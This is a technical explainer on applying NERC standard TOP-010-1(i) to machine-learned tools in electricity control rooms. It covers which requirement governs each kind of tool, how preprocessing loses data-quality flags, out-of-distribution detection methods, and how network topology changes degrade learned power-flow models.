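# Data quality and alarm monitoring under NERC standard TOP-010 when the analysis tools are learned

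## What TOP-010 requires of grid operators

TOP-010-1(i) is a mandatory reliability standard for organisations that run the high-voltage electricity grid in North America. They must assess the quality of the measurements and calculations that their control rooms rely on, show that quality to their staff, and act when poor quality interferes with their work. They must also have a monitor that alerts them when their alarm software has failed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, wrote TOP-010-1(i). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, approved it in September 2016.

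The examples of analysis in NERC's guidance on the standard come from programs that solve the equations of an electrical network. Control rooms can also use learned tools, which are software whose output comes from a model fitted to past or simulated data rather than only from equations and rules written by engineers. Such tools can forecast demand or wind power, estimate the state of the grid, screen for dangerous equipment losses or filter alarms. TOP-010 neither exempts nor describes them.

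### The control room and its software

Control room staff see the grid only through instruments. Meters in substations and power stations measure voltages, power flows and switch positions, and communication links carry these readings, called telemetry, to the control centre, typically every few seconds. The energy management system, a suite of programs that runs around the clock, stores and displays the readings and uses them to calculate many quantities that no meter measures directly.

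A program called the state estimator infers the voltages and flows of the whole network from imperfect telemetry. Some meters drift, some links drop out, and parts of the network have no meter at all, so the program computes the set of voltages that best fits the readings it has. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and calculates what would become overloaded or unstable after the loss of a given line, transformer or generator. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 600 megawatts and each can carry 1,000. The staff need to know beforehand that if one line trips, most of its power will move to the other, which may then have to carry close to 1,200.

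The alarm processor compares incoming values with their limits and alerts staff, by sound or on screen, to those that need attention. A large control room receives far more readings than anyone could watch, so staff depend on alarms to know where to look. Errors can pass from one stage to the next. For example, a stuck meter may distort the state estimate, giving contingency analysis the wrong starting point.

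NERC registers the organisations that do this work by role. A Transmission Operator runs a transmission system. A Balancing Authority balances supply and demand within its area. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wide area that usually includes several Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities. One organisation can hold more than one role. PJM, which runs the grid across all or parts of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, holds all three. A System Operator is the person who monitors and controls the grid in real time.

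Other NERC standards already require these bodies to monitor and analyse the grid. The main analysis duty is the Real-time Assessment, which uses real-time data to evaluate present grid conditions and conditions after a possible equipment loss. Transmission Operators and Reliability Coordinators must ensure that one is performed at least every 30 minutes, though a third party may supply it. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016), TOP-010 builds on these duties and creates no new obligation to monitor or assess. It concerns how far staff can trust the information on their screens while they do this work.

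### Requirements R1 to R4

The four requirements are worded as they were in the first version, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, and only two of their risk ratings have changed.

R1 concerns the real-time data that a Transmission Operator needs for monitoring and Real-time Assessments. The operator must put in place an "Operating Process or Operating Procedure" that covers the quality of these data. In NERC's vocabulary, a process sets out general steps with options, while a procedure lists specific steps for named positions to take in order. The document must include "criteria for evaluating the quality of Real-time data", provisions to indicate that quality to the System Operator, and actions to address quality problems with whoever supplies the data when those problems affect Real-time Assessments.

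The guidance suggests four signs of doubtful data: a value outside a set range, an analogue reading that has not updated within a set time, a telemetered value that someone has overridden by hand, and anything otherwise flagged as invalid or suspect. The first draft, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2015), required at least these four, but the final text gives them as examples and lets each operator choose its own criteria. For indicating data quality, the guidance mentions colour codes on the display and data quality flags. The suggested actions include notifying the supplier, switching to another data source, and entering a value by hand and keeping it up to date.

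The last part of R1 covers only the data problems that affect a Real-time Assessment, and an operator may handle lesser ones by its ordinary practices. The operator therefore needs to know which data matter, and under the guidance, the document should make clear to staff how to determine this. The operator must address these problems but does not have to resolve them. The drafters first wrote "resolve" and changed it to "address", which was closer to what they intended, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016). An operator may have little power to correct bad data from another company, as NERC acknowledged to FERC.

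R2 places the same duty on Balancing Authorities, but refers to their "analysis functions" instead of Real-time Assessments, which they do not have to perform. It covers the data that a Balancing Authority needs for these functions and for monitoring, and requires the Balancing Authority to act when poor data affect the functions.

R3 covers the results of analysis rather than the data. It requires each Transmission Operator to implement a process or procedure for the quality of the analysis in its Real-time Assessments, again with criteria for evaluating the quality, provisions to indicate it, and actions to address problems that affect the assessments. Balancing Authorities have no equivalent duty. The guidance lists state estimation, real-time contingency analysis and stability analysis as examples of the analysis covered. Its examples of criteria are "solution tolerances, mismatches with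 Real-time data, convergences", followed by "etc."

These terms come from how conventional programs work. A state estimator starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It converges if the steps shrink until the answer settles, and the solution tolerance is how small the last step must be before the program accepts the answer. A mismatch is a difference between a calculated value and the telemetry, and engineers have well-established statistical tests for it. NERC gave FERC a slightly different list, which adds the number of contingencies the program analysed out of the full set of possible ones. This addition is useful because a contingency analysis that stopped halfway can look much like one that found nothing wrong.

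R1 also specifies that the System Operator must see the indication, whereas R3 does not specify who must see it. The guidance for R3 refers to "operating personnel", which includes both System Operators and the staff who support real-time operations. An indicator on a support engineer's screen may therefore satisfy R3, but it would not be enough for data quality under R1.

R4 requires each Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority to have an alarm process monitor, a separate check that notifies System Operators when the software producing alarms has failed. In the 2003 blackout, operators at an Ohio utility did not know that their alarm software had stopped working. The guidance mentions "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors, which check for a regular signal from the alarm processor and give notice when it stops. The monitor may be an application inside the monitoring system or a separate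 system. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor. The drafters removed that word for clarity, but the monitor still must not fail when the alarm processor does.

NERC's parallel standard for Reliability Coordinators is IRO-018-1(i), *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. Its three requirements match R1, R3 and R4 of TOP-010 almost word for word but are numbered differently, which often causes confusion in documents that cover both.

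| TOP-010-1(i) | Applies to | Subject | Action is due when | Risk factor | Counterpart in IRO-018-1(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Transmission Operator | Real-time data for monitoring and Real-time Assessments | Poor data affect Real-time Assessments | High | R1 |
| R2 | Balancing Authority | Real-time data for monitoring and analysis functions | Poor data affect its analysis functions | High | None |
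| R3 | Transmission Operator | Analysis used in Real-time Assessments | Poor analysis affects Real-time Assessments | Medium | R2 |
| R4 | Both | Failure of the alarm processor | No action specified beyond the notification | Medium | R3 |

R1, R2 and R3 each require criteria, indication and actions, but none of them contains a numerical threshold. Each organisation sets its own figures for how old a reading may be before it counts as stale, how large a mismatch is too large, and what share of contingencies an analysis may leave out.

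TOP-010 deliberately leaves each organisation to decide which tools it needs. In 2008 a NERC task force had recommended making certain tools mandatory, including the state estimator and contingency analysis, but the team that drafted TOP-010 preferred what NERC called "technology-neutral" standards. FERC had taken a similar position in 2007, when it called for requirements about capabilities rather than particular products, because products become obsolete. An operator can therefore replace a conventional program with a learned one without any change to the standard. However, the guidance's example criteria fit the conventional program, so someone has to devise and defend new ones for the learned program.

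### Origin and risk ratings

The standard goes back to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off more than 61,800 megawatts of demand in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The joint US-Canadian investigation found that one cause was inadequate situational awareness, meaning that control room staff did not have an accurate picture of the state of the grid. Its Recommendation 22 called on NERC to "evaluate and adopt better real-time tools" for operators and Reliability Coordinators. NERC set up the Real-time Tools Best Practices Task Force in 2004, and it reported in 2008. R4 derives from one of the task force's recommendations, on the minimum availability of alarm tools.

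Meanwhile, federal law had made reliability standards mandatory. When FERC approved the first 83 in 2007, in Order No. 693, it directed NERC to require a minimum set of monitoring and analysis capabilities. NERC opened Project 2009-02 to do this, then paused it in early 2011 to prioritize other work. That September, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off cascading outages for 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. In their joint report, FERC and NERC recommended measures to keep real-time tools "adequate, operational, and run frequently enough". The project resumed in 2015. Industry voters approved the two standards in February 2016, NERC's board adopted them in May, and FERC approved them on 22 September.

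FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) corrected the violation risk factors that NERC had proposed for R1 and R2. Every NERC requirement carries such a factor, a rating that helps determine the penalty for a breach, and NERC had proposed "medium" for all of TOP-010. It argued that a breach could impair the ability to monitor and control the grid but was unlikely to lead to instability, separation or cascading failures, the test for a high rating. FERC found this unpersuasive for R1 and R2. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had listed the lack of effective real-time diagnostic support among its four groups of causes. The duties to monitor and assess the grid also already carried a high rating, and FERC thought it "incongruous" to rate the accuracy of the underlying data any lower.

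The second argument also seems to apply to R3, since an assessment depends on its calculations as much as on its data. FERC did not apply it there, and R3 and R4 both stayed at medium. As a result, oddly, a breach involving the meter readings that go into a state estimator starts from a higher rating than one involving the estimate it produces.

NERC filed the new ratings on 7 November 2016 in *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* (2016), and the revised versions took the suffix "(i)". FERC accepted the change that December. Both standards became enforceable on 1 April 2018 (Coyne, 2018, *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement*). British Columbia, which adopts NERC's standards through its own utilities commission, made the original TOP-010-1 mandatory from October 2020, so the copy in circulation there shows medium ratings throughout.

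### The version in force in late 2026

TOP-010-1(i) was still the current version in autumn 2026, as far as the published lists of NERC's work show. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), dated 5 August, lists neither TOP-010 nor IRO-018 among its open projects. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a briefing for PJM's System Operations Subcommittee on 2 September, includes neither standard in its overview of current and discontinued NERC projects. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*, a list with entries as recent as July 2026, also still includes IRO-018-1(i).

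The draft plan lists artificial intelligence tools among the main subjects of standards work over the next three years, along with cloud technology and the large computing loads that data centres place on the grid, but none of the projects it names deals with such tools in the control room. NERC has also postponed its periodic reviews of existing standards until it has a new drafting process, which it expects in the second half of 2027. TOP-010 is not among the seven standards now due for review. On a ten-year cycle, it would be due in 2028.

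The scope of TOP-010 may still change indirectly. In Order No. 901 (2023), FERC directed NERC to take better account of solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. To that end, *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (Gibfried, Skeath and Smith, 2025) proposed revising the definition of Real-time Assessment to cover the behavior of these plants individually and in the aggregate. It listed TOP-010 and IRO-018 only as related standards to check for impact, and NERC's project page, *Project 2025-03 Order No. 901 Operational Studies*, does not include either among the affected standards. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) reported that the project was balloting changes to two other standards, FAC-011 and TOP-003, in July 2026. But R1 and R3 of TOP-010 both take their scope from the Real-time Assessment. If the definition expands to include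 more plants, operators will have to evaluate the quality of more data and calculations, even if the text of TOP-010 stays the same. Anyone applying the standard therefore needs the current definition in NERC's glossary as well as the requirements.

Cross-references in the guidance also need care. The guidance for TOP-010-1 points to TOP-003-3 for the list of data that an operator must collect, but Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability body for most of Texas, gave 1 October 2026 as the enforcement date of a later version, TOP-003-7. The guidance is not binding. In 2019 NERC moved the guidance for IRO-018-1(i) into a separate document and kept the version number, reasoning that nothing enforceable had changed.

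### Silent errors

The criteria in the guidance work best on a tool whose failures are easy to detect. If an estimator fails to converge, it gives no usable answer, and the staff know it. If it converges but its answer conflicts with the telemetry, the staff can measure the mismatch. A learned tool may give neither sign. Many learned models calculate their output in a single pass, so they have no iterations that could fail to converge, and they return a number for any input in the right format, even one very different from the training data.

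A silent error is a materially wrong output that arrives on time, in the normal format and without a warning. Suppose a utility uses a learned state estimator fitted to two years of archived cases. Two lines are then out of service at the same time, which never happened in those two years. The model estimates the flow on a third line at 610 megawatts, but the true flow is 790 and the limit is 750. The meter on that line is out of order, so no reading reveals the error. The alarm processor compares 610 with 750 and raises no alarm.

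Conventional programs can also produce silent errors, for instance when their network model has a switch in the wrong position, but the usual checks have less to test when the estimator is learned. In the example, the remaining telemetry is fresh and within range, so the data pass the criteria the guidance suggests for R1. Convergence, the most familiar criterion under R3, does not apply. The alarm processor is running, so the monitor required by R4 sends no notification. The utility might meet all four requirements and still have an overloaded line that nobody knows about.

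TOP-010 lets each utility choose its own quality indicators, which are measurements or flags that staff use to judge how far they can rely on a data point or result. For people applying the standard to learned tools, or checking whether others have applied it properly, the question at each step is whether the chosen indicator can detect errors that the tool itself gives no sign of.

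## Deciding which requirement covers a learned tool

TOP-010 has no category for learned tools. The requirement that covers one depends on how staff and other programs use its output. The standard is technology-neutral, so how the tool produces that output does not affect which requirement applies.

The same model can therefore fall under R1 at one utility, under R3 at another, and outside the standard at a third that is only trying it out. The distinction matters because R1 is stricter than R3 about who must see the quality indicator and carries the higher risk rating.

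### Four tests

The first question is whether a Transmission Operator uses the tool's output in its Real-time Assessment. If it does, R3 requires criteria for the quality of that output. The tool need not resemble a state estimator or a contingency analysis for R3 to apply, because the guidance's list of examples ends with "other studies used for Real-time Assessments". The operator also need not own or run the tool, because R3 refers to the analysis "used in" the assessment.

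Some tools would affect the assessment only indirectly. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that read outage tickets to find those that would put new transmission equipment into service. PJM found the text preparation too complex and left the job to people. If PJM had adopted the classifier, a missed ticket might have left a new line out of the network model, and later assessments would have used an incomplete model. R3's wording fits such a tool loosely, but leaving the tool out would be hard to defend.

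Next, the operator should check whether the tool's output is used in place of a measurement. If staff or programs treat it as they would a meter reading, R1 covers it for a Transmission Operator and R2 for a Balancing Authority. NERC's guidance on TOP-010 includes values that someone has typed in over a reading, so real-time data doesn't have to come from a meter. A learned value that replaces the reading from a failed meter serves the same purpose as a typed one.

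The third test is whether the tool produces, groups or hides alarms. If it does, it is in effect part of the alarm processor, and R4 applies. A practical check is whether a System Operator could miss an alarm because of something the tool did.

The remaining output is advice, which staff can ignore and can check against something else. PJM's pilot chatbot, which searches its manuals and tariff, is clearly advice, and TOP-010 does not cover it. A learned method that PJM tested for planning load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, is less clearly advice. During a storm in 2022, with 16 transmission outages, PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to shed load in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's usual tools are designed for one contingency and one overloaded element at a time. The new method calculates how much load to shed to relieve several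 constraints together, and uses machine learning to suggest which distribution feeders to disconnect. Tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report that an operator would still have to verify the plan before PJM sent it to a transmission owner.

The method counts as advice only while the operator has the time and means to carry out that check. If staff start passing on the suggestions unread, the tool's role has changed, even though nobody has changed the software. Operators should therefore repeat the tests from time to time and base the answers on what staff actually do. They should apply all four each time, since a tool can meet more than one.

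### Five tools

The table applies the tests to five kinds of learned tool and lists two uses of the alarm summariser separately. The last column gives requirement numbers in IRO-018-1(i), the parallel standard for Reliability Coordinators.

| Tool and use | Transmission Operator | Balancing Authority | Reliability Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimator whose result goes into the Real-time Assessment | R3 | No duty on the result | R2 |
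| Contingency screen that picks the cases for full calculation | R3 | No duty on the result | R2 |
| Load or solar forecast for the coming hours | None on a narrow reading; R3 on a broad one, if staff use it in the assessment | No duty on the forecast; R2 for the real-time data it takes in | None on a narrow reading; R2 on a broad one |
| Estimate of unmetered rooftop solar, used as a reading | R1 | R2 | R1 |
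| Language model that summarises alarms, with the full list still in view | Advice; R3 on a broad reading, if staff use it in the assessment | Advice | Advice; R2 on a broad reading |
| Language model whose summary replaces or shortens the list | R4 | R4 | R3 |

The state estimator is the easiest tool to classify, because the guidance names state estimation as an example under R3. But R1 also applies if the control room displays the estimated flow on a line whose meter has failed, or compares that estimate with alarm limits, because the estimate is then used in place of a measurement.

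A contingency screen sorts thousands of possible equipment losses and passes the most worrying to a conventional program for full calculation. It belongs under R3, even though every number staff see comes from the conventional program, because nobody calculates the cases it drops and it therefore determines what the assessment can find. NERC suggests measuring how many contingencies the program analysed, but that criterion needs care here. If the screen passes 200 cases out of 3,000 and the program solves all 200, a display that uses 200 as the total will show 100 per cent.

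Rooftop solar panels usually sit behind the customer's meter, so grid operators see only demand minus solar output. Suppose a substation draws 40 megawatts and a model estimates that the panels downstream are producing 25. Consumption is then 65 megawatts, and the substation will draw that much if a disturbance disconnects the panels. The operator's programs use the estimate as they would a meter reading, which makes it data under R1.

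An operator could argue that the 25 is the result of a calculation and so belongs under R3. For a Transmission Operator, that would change the risk rating and who must see the indicator, but one of the two requirements would still apply. A Balancing Authority has no R3, so the same argument would leave it with no duty to evaluate the estimate. Classifying the estimate by its use avoids this gap, because both control rooms use it as they would a meter reading. But if the same model predicts rooftop output for an hour from now, it is producing a forecast, and the classification may change.

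Whether R4 applies to the language model depends on whether its summary replaces the original alarms. If the System Operator still receives every alarm, a poor summary wastes time and may mislead, but it doesn't hide any alarms. If the System Operator receives only the summary, an alarm it omits may never reach anyone, so R4 applies. However, a monitor designed to detect a stopped program might not detect a bad summary.

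### Can a forecast be an input to a Real-time Assessment?

The definition of Real-time Assessment determines whether R3 covers a forecast. FERC and ERO Enterprise's *Real-time Assessments* (2021) repeats the definition, which says that the assessment uses real-time data to evaluate "existing (pre-Contingency) and potential (post-Contingency) operating conditions". The assessment must reflect applicable inputs "including, but not limited to" a list that contains load, generation output levels, outages, equipment ratings and interchange (power exchanged with neighbouring areas).

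On the narrow reading, a forecast is not an input, because "potential" conditions are those that would follow the loss of a line or generator now, not those expected later in the day. For example, interchange is on the list of inputs, and PJM once built a learned forecast of its net interchange. But an assessment at five o'clock requires the interchange at five, and a forecast for six does not show whether the grid could withstand an equipment loss at five.

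The broad reading starts from the words "but not limited to". ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes the assessment in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) as one made by people, who weigh the output of the state estimator and contingency analysis along with other information. If they also look at a solar forecast before concluding that the grid is secure, the forecast is part of that other information. NERC told FERC that operators must use "whatever analysis is necessary" to evaluate system conditions.

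The narrow reading fits the definition better, and ReliabilityFirst was advising on internal controls, not ruling on what R3 covers. A forecast can still fall under TOP-010 in two ways. First, state estimators often need assumed values for places without meters, and a load forecast for the present hour can supply them. R1 then applies on either reading, because the forecast is replacing a measurement. Second, if the operator's written procedure includes consulting the forecast during the Real-time Assessment, the operator will struggle to argue that the assessment does not use it. A cautious operator would set R3 criteria for every forecast that the procedure mentions.

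### The gap for Balancing Authorities

Neither reading applies to a Balancing Authority, which does not have to perform Real-time Assessments and so has no counterpart to R3. Yet it depends on forecasts more than the other two bodies do, because it must balance supply and demand and many power stations need hours of notice to start.

Suppose a learned forecast puts this evening's peak at 28,000 megawatts and the actual peak is 30,000. The weather and load data used in the forecast were all fresh and within range, so the Balancing Authority has met R2. TOP-010 does not require it to have criteria for judging the forecast itself, or to tell its System Operators that the forecast is doubtful. TOP-001 requires Balancing Authorities to notify their Reliability Coordinator of outages of monitoring and assessment capabilities, but a wrong forecast delivered on time is hard to call an outage.

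An auditor would have little basis for finding a breach of R2 in a poor forecast made from good data. TOP-010 does not define "analysis functions", so one could count a Balancing Authority's forecast as data that those functions need, because it is an input to other calculations, such as how much generation to hold in reserve. But the guidance describes the duty to act under R2 as one about "data point quality issues", and its examples are the same four signs of a bad reading that it gives for R1. The wording of R2 also separates data quality from analysis by referring to data quality that "affects" analysis.

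The gap remains even for an entity with several registrations. PJM holds all three, but its duties on analysis quality apply only to analysis it uses in Real-time Assessments. They do not cover a forecast used only to schedule generation.

The gap is less dangerous for a demand forecast than it would be for a state estimate. Operators may never notice a bad estimate of the flow on an unmetered line, but they can see a forecast error when actual demand arrives, and Balancing Authorities hold reserves for such errors. However, the error may appear too late to start a power station that is slow to come online, so a Balancing Authority that relies on a learned forecast has good reason to apply the elements of R3 to it voluntarily.

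### How far operators use learned tools

Forecasting is also where operators have gone furthest with machine learning. In a survey that NERC reported in November 2024, with about 40 answers for each use, load prediction scored 2.83 on a scale of 0 to 5 and state estimation scored 1.48. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, describes a similar survey from late 2022 and early 2023. It had 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's working group picked five uses for closer study, partly for their maturity, including renewable forecasting, an alarm assistant and dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. In *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024),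 the group's convenor reported on a survey of 110 experts, apparently the same one, and concluded that system operators would have to adapt their research and development before such tools could advance faster.

PJM's interchange forecast performed very well on some of the connections with neighbouring areas. PJM planned to put it into production but dropped it because no dedicated staff were available to evaluate and maintain it. Another PJM project looked for anomalies in demand at individual points on the grid. The team could see a storm cross the area in the results, but the anomalies gave no guidance on what to do, and PJM ended that project too.

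*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, lists two learned forecasts already in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers with flexible consumption. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update hourly. They average several models and use a further model for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to identify and analyse market issues. On that description the forecasts are advisory, and TOP-010 hardly applies to them.

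In August 2025, the tools that would clearly fall under TOP-010 were still only possibilities at ERCOT. ERCOT thought machine learning might speed up its security-constrained optimal power flow, a calculation so slow that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies. If those studies serve the Real-time Assessment, a learned version of the calculation would need quality criteria under R3 of TOP-010 or R2 of IRO-018-1(i). ERCOT also considered having language models interpret the state of the grid and recommend actions in emergencies. Their output could begin as advice and become part of the assessment as staff came to rely on it.

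There is less evidence about the wider industry. Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's main research body in the United States, as saying that executives who were sceptical of AI five years ago now use it in "innovative projects". Renshaw mentions drones and cloud computing alongside AI, so his remark is weak evidence about control rooms. Use of learned tools may also have grown since these accounts appeared. The accounts do suggest that learned tools are most common in forecasting, where TOP-010's requirement on analysis quality is weakest.

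Any count of such tools may also be too low. NERC's 2024 survey found that some staff did not know that a product they used contained machine learning. A vendor can add a learned component in an upgrade without operators noticing, so asking staff for a list of their AI tools will miss some. It is safer to list every output that goes into the Real-time Assessment, stands in for a reading or affects which alarms appear, and then ask the supplier of each how the software produces it.

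## Checking the data that enter a learned tool

NERC's guidance lists four signs of doubtful data: values that are out of range, late, entered by hand or otherwise suspect. All four are worth checking in the inputs of a learned tool, but the software that prepares the data can discard the flags that mark them before the model runs. The checks also cover only one reading at a time, so they can miss a combination of readings that each look normal but together cause the tool to go wrong.

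### How preprocessing loses quality flags

A reading normally reaches the control centre with quality flags attached. The flags can come from the substation equipment, the control centre's own software or a neighbouring company that passes the reading on. *Stale Data Detection*, an informal guide for control system users, lists nine flags that mark data from another site as poor, including "old", "over range", "telemetry failed", "remote suspect" and "remote replaced".

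The guide also describes a fault that none of these flags reveals. It calls a nonzero value with good quality stale if the value does not fluctuate as expected. If a sensor freezes and the link keeps resending its last value every few seconds, the reading is never late, so a check has to test whether the value itself changes.

Many learned models accept only a fixed list of numbers, with no gaps and no place for a data-quality flag, so a preprocessing step fills any gaps first. Suppose a meter fails while the true flow is 65 megawatts. The preprocessing drops the bad reading and inserts the meter's average from the training data, which is 40 megawatts. It then rescales each input by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so the model receives exactly zero, the average rescaled value, which any later range check will pass.

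Other common steps have similar effects. Repeating the last good value can give it a new time stamp, so it passes the test for late data. Clipping replaces an absurd reading of 9,999 with the highest permitted value. An hourly average may be calculated from only three good readings out of twelve, with no indication that the other nine were missing or bad.

Filling a gap in the data is often reasonable, but losing the record of what was filled is harmful. Each input should keep its original quality flag, the time of its last real measurement, and a mark showing whether and how the software replaced it. The tool's output then needs its own quality flag, derived from these records.

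The simplest rule gives the output the worst quality flag among its inputs. But with 500 inputs, at least one will nearly always be bad, and staff will learn to ignore a permanent warning. A better rule weighs each input by its effect on the output. Engineers can measure this by taking archived cases with complete data, replacing one input with its fill value and recording how much the output changes. The output needs no flag if losing a meter shifts an estimated flow by 2 megawatts, but it should carry one if the shift is 90 megawatts on a line with a 750-megawatt limit. Engineers should also test pairs of meters, because losing one may have little effect only while the other is still working.

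Such a test would also help System Operators "measure the impact of data accuracy", as FERC and ERO Enterprise recommended after discussions with nine control rooms. They also advised judging quality by comparing redundant data, which helps, but the second source can be the faulty one. PJM (2020) summarised a case in which an operator's main data link with other companies became suspect and its systems switched to the backup. An indexing error in the backup then changed the status of hundreds of external devices, which split the modelled network into two isolated areas, and the state estimator stopped converging. According to NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020), the operator asked its Reliability Coordinator to monitor contingencies and used a simpler backup calculation in the meantime. The failure to converge made the trouble obvious,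 but a learned estimator might have returned an answer for the false network. It therefore needs a separate check on its switch data, such as a count of devices that changed status at once.

### Ordinary readings in an unlikely combination

Suppose a utility's summer data show a correlation of 0.9 between temperature and load. One afternoon, the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the load is 1.5 below its own. Both readings pass a range check, because about one reading in seven lies at least that far from its average. But a hot afternoon with low load is very unusual for this utility.

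The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the pair is by taking the correlation into account. For two values z₁ and z₂, each in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation ρ, it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Here the top line is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55 and the bottom line is 0.19, so d² is 45. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99.9 per cent of pairs have a d² below 13.8, so this pair is far outside the limit. If both values were 1.5 above average, the middle term would change sign and d² would be only 2.4. Two values with a correlation of 0.9 rarely differ by much. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and in the first pair the difference is 3.

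A faulty thermometer could produce the odd pair, but so could a public holiday, a large customer shutting down or a surge in rooftop solar output. In the last three cases the readings are correct, but the model's training data included too few similar cases. The guidance's category of otherwise suspect data is broad enough to cover readings flagged by this kind of test. However, if staff replace a correct reading as bad data, they hide the event they need to see. Until they know the cause, they should keep the readings and mark the tool's output as doubtful. For a tool under R3, the distance then becomes a criterion for the quality of the analysis.

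### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a model was trained or tested on. Detectors score how unfamiliar each input is, and most need only stored examples of familiar inputs, not examples of abnormal ones.

The Mahalanobis distance extends to any number of inputs. Engineers calculate the average μ of the familiar inputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. The score of a new input x is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors, notes that the method depends on a good estimate of the covariance and assumes that familiar data form a roughly elliptical cloud. A full year of temperature and load data often breaks that assumption, because both heating and air conditioning raise demand, which bends the cloud in the middle. As a simple remedy, engineers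 can set separate limits for each season.

Testing many inputs together can also hide a contradiction between two of them. The 99.9 per cent limit rises from 13.8 for two inputs to about 268 for 200. If the temperature and load in the example are independent of the other 198 inputs, those 198 contribute about 198 to the total on an ordinary day. The contradictory pair adds 45, which brings the total to about 243, still below the limit, so the detector raises no alarm. The test is therefore worth running on small groups of related inputs as well as on the whole set.

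Density methods don't assume that the familiar cases form an ellipse. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each familiar case and adds up the bumps, so the total is high where past cases are crowded and low where they are sparse. A new input is unfamiliar if the total there is low. This method works even when the familiar cases form a curved cloud, but *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that it gets worse as the number of input variables grows and that it depends on choosing a good width for the bumps. A related method measures the distance from the new input to the nearest few familiar cases.

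Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It should rebuild familiar inputs almost exactly. In the example, the best way to compress temperature and load into one number is to keep their average. The pair +1.5 and −1.5 averages to 0 and is rebuilt as 0 and 0, a large error. The pair +1.5 and +1.5 is rebuilt exactly, but so is +6 and +6, which is far beyond anything in the data. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists this as a general weakness of autoencoders, which can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well. In this case, an ordinary range check would catch the pair +6 and +6.

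Any of these detectors can miss individually familiar readings that arrive in an impossible order if it checks only one moment at a time. One way to check sequences is to predict the next state from the present one and score the difference between the predicted and actual states, as a detector in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

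### When the network changes

Switching routinely creates unfamiliar conditions that a check on loads and generation cannot detect. When a line goes out of service, the same loads and generation produce different voltages. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls this an operator shift, since the relation the model learned has changed even if its inputs have not. The paper adds that giving the model a map of the new network doesn't by itself solve the problem.

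*Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) tested eight neural networks that calculate voltages from loads on 50 versions of a standard 14-node test grid, each with different line connections. After training on the original version only, the networks passed a "practical" test of physical consistency in 10 to 22 per cent of cases across all 50 versions. On the 20 versions furthest from the original, with load patterns also changed, no answer from any network passed. The test was lenient, as it allowed errors in the power balance of up to twice the typical load.

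However, the grid was tiny, and even when Liu and colleagues trained the networks on all 50 versions, at most 19 per cent of answers passed. The experiment is better evidence that these changes matter than of how a commercial product would perform. Training on more grids may not be enough either. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports that training on several grids of up to 118 nodes did not close the performance gap on an unseen 500-node grid.

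Operators should also ask suppliers which test conditions their accuracy figures cover. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons often did not test models on network layouts withheld from training. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of 792 publications on power systems, describes guaranteeing robustness to topology errors, bad data and shifted conditions as the main open challenge for learned state estimation.

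The software can check switching directly by comparing the lines now in service with the combinations in the training data and flagging any combination that is not there. This check would have caught the double outage in the earlier example of a silent error, provided that the switch position data were correct. When a combination is flagged, engineers may also want to know how different it is from those in the training data. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) used a statistical distance between network layouts, based on features such as how many lines meet at each node. It trained models on nine local networks and tested them on a tenth, repeating this for each network in turn. The most dissimilar network also gave the worst median results. This is encouraging, but one extreme case does not show that the distance can rank networks that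 differ less.

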